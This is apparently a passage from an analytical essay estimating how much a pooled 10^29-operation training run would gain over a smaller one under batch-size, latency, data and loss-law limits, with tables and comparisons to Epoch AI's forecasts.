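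The three gains differ less when converted into years of compute growth. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 100-fold gain equals 2.9 years of growth, a 64-fold gain 2.6 years and a 19-fold gain 1.8 years. So even a pool that hits the batch limit immediately would put its owner almost two years ahead of the trend, provided the loss law holds for such an undertrained model.

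### What would raise or lower these values

The 19-fold figure is too low if the developer can still benefit from a larger batch. Suppose the original run is compute-optimal in effective tokens and its batch is exactly at the critical size. If the critical size is fixed, the best combination of a larger batch and a larger model raises the value of the pool from 19 to about 23. If the critical size grows as the 0.47 power of the number of effective tokens, as Zhang and colleagues measured, the value rises to about 32. In that case, the best model is 28 times larger instead of 100 times, and the batch is 3.6 times larger.

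The figure could be too high because larger models usually have more layers, which lengthen the shortest efficient step. On the usual trend, a model with 290 trillion parameters has about 720 layers, and its shortest efficient step takes nearly one second by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. A run with two-second steps would not have to slow down. But if the original run was already taking its shortest possible steps, each added layer would reduce the number of steps it could complete. If depth followed the usual trend, the developer would do best to stop at about 19 times the original parameters, and the pool would be worth less than three times the original run. Adding only width would keep all the steps and make the pool worth about nine times the original run, after allowing for the model's poor shape.

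Communication between chips is another reason to expect a smaller gain from pooling. A run of 10^29 operations exceeds the 2 × 10^28 at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100 clusters to start losing efficiency, so 40% utilization may be optimistic. The chips are also spread across many sites, and the largest, Colossus 2, has under a tenth of the 16 million H100e in the pool. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's figures, that the 60 or so largest data centres account for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

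Connecting the sites may not be a major obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centres, in line with current trends, would be enough for training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 operations.

Lower utilization also reduces a pool's value by less when the batch limit has already reduced it. Suppose utilization falls from 40% to 20%, and the developer trains a smaller model to keep the same number of steps.

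| When the batch limit binds | Value at 40% utilization | Value at 20% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 times | 50 times |
| After the first tenfold | 64 times | 40 times |
| At once | 19 times | 15 times |

In the last row, half of the pool's output adds only a quarter to its value. An actor in that position shouldn't pay much for faster networks unless they also shorten the steps.

Scarce text, by contrast, reduces the gain most when batch size never limits the run, because that run needs 580 trillion tokens, 37 times as many as Llama 3 405B used. Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by 2030, but this includes images, audio, video and repeated passes over the same data. If the developer could find only 180 trillion good tokens, the gain from pooling would be 64-fold, however large a batch it could use. With 58 trillion, the gain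 would be 19-fold.

The loss law is probably the weakest part of the calculation. At 0.2 tokens per parameter, the worst-case run lies outside the range where the law fits. Videau and colleagues' alternative law, fitted to their own runs, lowers the middle case from 64 to 41 and the worst case from 19 to about 6. The same form of law gives 68 and 23 when fitted to the other large collection of runs they used.

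A developer would need time to test such a model at smaller scales before committing a whole pool to it. Berg and Ho give this as one reason their projection could be too aggressive, and suggest it partly explains why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected.

### Is undertraining a plausible way out?

The latency wall is the point at which no number of chips can finish a training run on time. Epoch AI calls undertraining an implausible way to get past it because an undertrained model is less capable for the same compute.

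When the batch limit binds immediately, a compute-optimal run could match the pooled run's result with 81% less compute. That matters to anyone deciding whether to buy 16 million H100e for a single run. Expanding the pool from tenfold to hundredfold takes ten times as many chips but only triples the effective compute.

But an actor that already has the chips should compare the undertrained run with the next best use of the surplus chips. The objection is based on a comparison with a compute-optimal run of the same total compute, which the batch limit rules out. If the surplus chips would otherwise sit idle, tripling the effective compute costs little more than electricity and engineers' time, and the larger model is clearly worth training.

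Surplus chips are unlikely to be idle at the moment. Epoch AI describes supply as tight, with hourly GPU prices up about 30% in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. At that price, which is at most $50,000 per H100e per year, the last 90% of the pool, or 14.4 million H100e, would rent for up to $180 billion over 90 days. The real figure would be much lower, because the deal may include a large premium and renting out most of the world's chips at once would drive the price down. Still, an owner would not give up even a tenth of that sum for only a slightly better model.

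Demand may keep growing, too. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla) finds that demand for generated tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier AI agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye don't assume anyone will pay for all of that work, and say supply could exceed demand. Such a glut of agents would make idle chips much more common and strengthen the case for oversized models.

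The other big use is research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that developers put a lot of their compute into experiments to find the best training recipes. In the calculation above, the last 90% of the pool triples the run's effective compute when the batch limit binds at once. As a rough test, using the same chips for experiments would be equally good for this run if they could find a recipe that gets the same loss from a third of the compute. The recipe would also improve every later run, while the larger model costs more to serve. But the experiments have to finish before the run starts, and an actor in a hurry may not have time for them.

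So Epoch AI's conclusion holds for most companies planning what to buy, and for owners who can rent out their chips or use them for good experiments. It is much weaker for a pool whose members have agreed to use it for one run, or for a government project that has already paid for its hardware and whose goal is to get the most capable model by a certain date.

### Which assumption matters most

The three cases rest on assumptions about when the batch limit binds, but this can also be calculated from the critical batch size, the time per step and the deadline. The table gives results calculated this way for the same two 90-day runs, of 10^27 and 10^29 operations. Both runs use the best mix of batch size and model size under the rule for a capped number of steps. The value of the pool is the ratio of their effective compute.

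| Critical batch size | 1-second steps | 2-second steps | 10-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by Bergsma and colleagues' law | 93 times | 86 times | 49 times |
| Fixed at 17 million tokens (Merrill and colleagues' plateau) | 29 times | 18 times | 6 times |
| Fixed at 4 million tokens (the 100-day example) | 11 times | 7 times | 3 times |

With two-second steps, the answer varies by a factor of more than twelve depending on the critical batch size assumed. Cutting the step time from ten seconds to one changes it by a factor of about five in the middle row, and by a factor of only two if the critical batch size keeps growing.

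The deadline matters less. Epoch AI assumes that runs last between two and nine months. With the same chips, two-second steps and a critical batch size of 17 million tokens, the pool is worth 16 times the smaller run over two months and 27 times over nine. (A nine-month run also does more computation in total, but so does the smaller run it is compared with.)

Some of these values are well below 19, the value when the limit takes effect as soon as compute grows beyond the smaller run, because the smaller run is already past its limit. With a critical batch size of 4 million tokens and two-second steps, the best model for 10^27 operations has 7.4 trillion parameters and only 1.3 effective tokens per parameter, so most of its reducible loss already comes from the token term.

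A larger model helps most in the middle of the table. At 17 million tokens and two seconds, the best way to use a hundred times the compute is to make the model about 22 times larger, with 104 trillion parameters, and the batch 4.6 times larger, with 41 million tokens. Under Bergsma and colleagues' law, a developer that can find 450 trillion training tokens can stay much closer to the compute-optimal ratio and has little reason to oversize the model.

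No published experiment comes close to showing which row is right. The larger run in the top row has about 370 trillion effective tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as the largest run in Bergsma and colleagues' comparisons of batch sizes. Epoch AI also saw larger batches as the most plausible way past the latency wall, and suspected in 2024 that the leading developers already had unpublished laws for the critical batch size. A group planning a pool would learn more about the pool's value from those laws than from better estimates of chips or deadlines.
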